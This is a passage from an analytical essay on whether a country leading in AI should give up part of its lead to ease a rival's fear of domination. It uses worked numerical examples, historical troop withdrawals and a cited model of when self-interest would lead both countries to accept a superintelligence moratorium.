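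Small steps can fail to reach the rival's minimum for two other reasons. A legislature that reviews the policy after two months will see costs of 3 and no result, and may cancel it just before it would have worked. The steps may also be too slow. If the leader gives up one month of its lead at a time and watches for three months after each step, it needs about a year to give up four months. A rival that expects to be helpless within six months will attack before then.

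Time lost to pauses may not accumulate. At Parrack's estimated ratios, the leader gains about 0.87 months on the rival for every month of research at full speed. If it paused for one month in every three, it would lose one month and regain about 1.7 in the other two, so its lead would keep growing. Losses from cuts in computing power would be more likely to accumulate.

The leader must also offer more of its lead if it can later take back what it shares. If the rival counts each reversible month as only half a month, the leader must offer its entire eight-month lead to meet a four-month minimum.

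Chadefaux mentions two troop withdrawals with different results. India and Pakistan pulled their forces back from their border in October 2002, and tension fell. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered French troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border. General Joffre later reversed the order. Germany declared war on France four days after Viviani gave it. The withdrawal may have made a border clash less likely, but it did nothing about Germany's fear of Russia.

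### What each position assumes

People who would give up nothing often value each month of lead highly. Thiessen thinks a lost lead may be impossible to recover. In the original example, if every month were worth more than 3.5 from the start, giving up four months would no longer be worthwhile. Others expect little benefit from giving up any lead. If Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive war is unlikely, the first term is small and the argument depends on acquiescence.

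A longer lead might encourage cooperation. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls, and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. If so, giving up lead would make acquiescence less likely. If the probability of acquiescence fell from 10% to 5%, the gain of 9 in the example would become a loss of 1.5, and the four-month sacrifice would lose 4.5 overall. A longer lead could plausibly encourage cooperation from a rival that gives up when it is far behind, but it may also frighten the rival, which could raise the risk of attack.

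*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a bleaker reason to expect no acquiescence. In its model, a country that waits still suffers the disaster if the winner fails to control its AI. The severity of a disaster therefore does not affect when a country deploys its system, whereas a more destructive nuclear war would make a first strike less attractive. If the rival thinks like this, the second term is zero and a four-month sacrifice loses 3. This result assumes that waiting does nothing to make a disaster less likely. If a slower rival gave the leader time to make its systems safer, both would have a reason to wait.

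The case for giving up some lead is strongest for people who think that losing a month does little harm or that safety needs much more time. Parrack's argument about computing power supports the first view. If each lost month set the leader back by only 1, a four-month sacrifice would gain 10, and the leader could give up all eight months without a net loss. But a rival that knew how easily the leader could regain those months would ask for more of them, so its minimum would rise too. Lifland's view that safety needs many years of slowdown implies a far higher value for acquiescence. If acquiescence were worth more than about 63 instead of 30, even giving up the whole lead would be worthwhile if the rival demanded it.

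Amodei wants coordinated pacing that keeps the American lead. An equal slowdown by both countries would not weaken American security, but it would leave the rival as far behind as before and do little to ease its fear of domination. With the example's four-month figures for acquiescence and exploitation, an equal slowdown would gain 6, the same as the four-month sacrifice. That gain depends on the rival becoming 30 percentage points more likely to hold back while staying behind, and Salib doubts that China would accept permanent second place.

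Some people think no country should seek dominance. Patell and Guest mention two versions of this position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deliberately preserving a balance of AI capabilities, and Katzke and Futerman propose not building superintelligence. On either view, the part of a lead that could bring dominance has little or even negative security value, because it creates the danger that the leader must then make sacrifices to reduce.

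*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interest alone would lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Coming out ahead safely is worth 1 to a country, and coming second is worth 1 − W. A country that races and wins gets a safe result with probability s and otherwise suffers a catastrophe that costs it C. It prefers a mutual moratorium to racing alone if

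C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (its chance of losing) − 1.

B is how much a country improves its odds by racing while the other stops. Its chance of losing is for the case where both race or both stop. The country behind is more likely to lose, so it needs a greater fear of catastrophe than the leader does before it will stop.

Suppose W is 1, s is 0.9 and B is 1, and the leader has a 70% chance of winning. The leader prefers the moratorium if the loss from a catastrophe would be at least 0.9, but the rival prefers it only if the loss would be at least 3.4. If both estimate the loss at 3, the rival races unless the leader gives up enough of its lead to cut its chance of winning to 63%. If both estimate it at 4, no sacrifice is necessary, and at 2 even giving up the whole lead would not be enough.

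A credible promise to share would work by lowering W, the loss from coming second. If the rival believed the promise enough to lower W from 1 to 0.8, it would accept the moratorium whenever the loss from a catastrophe was above about 2.5. If that loss were 3, the leader would not have to give up any of its lead.
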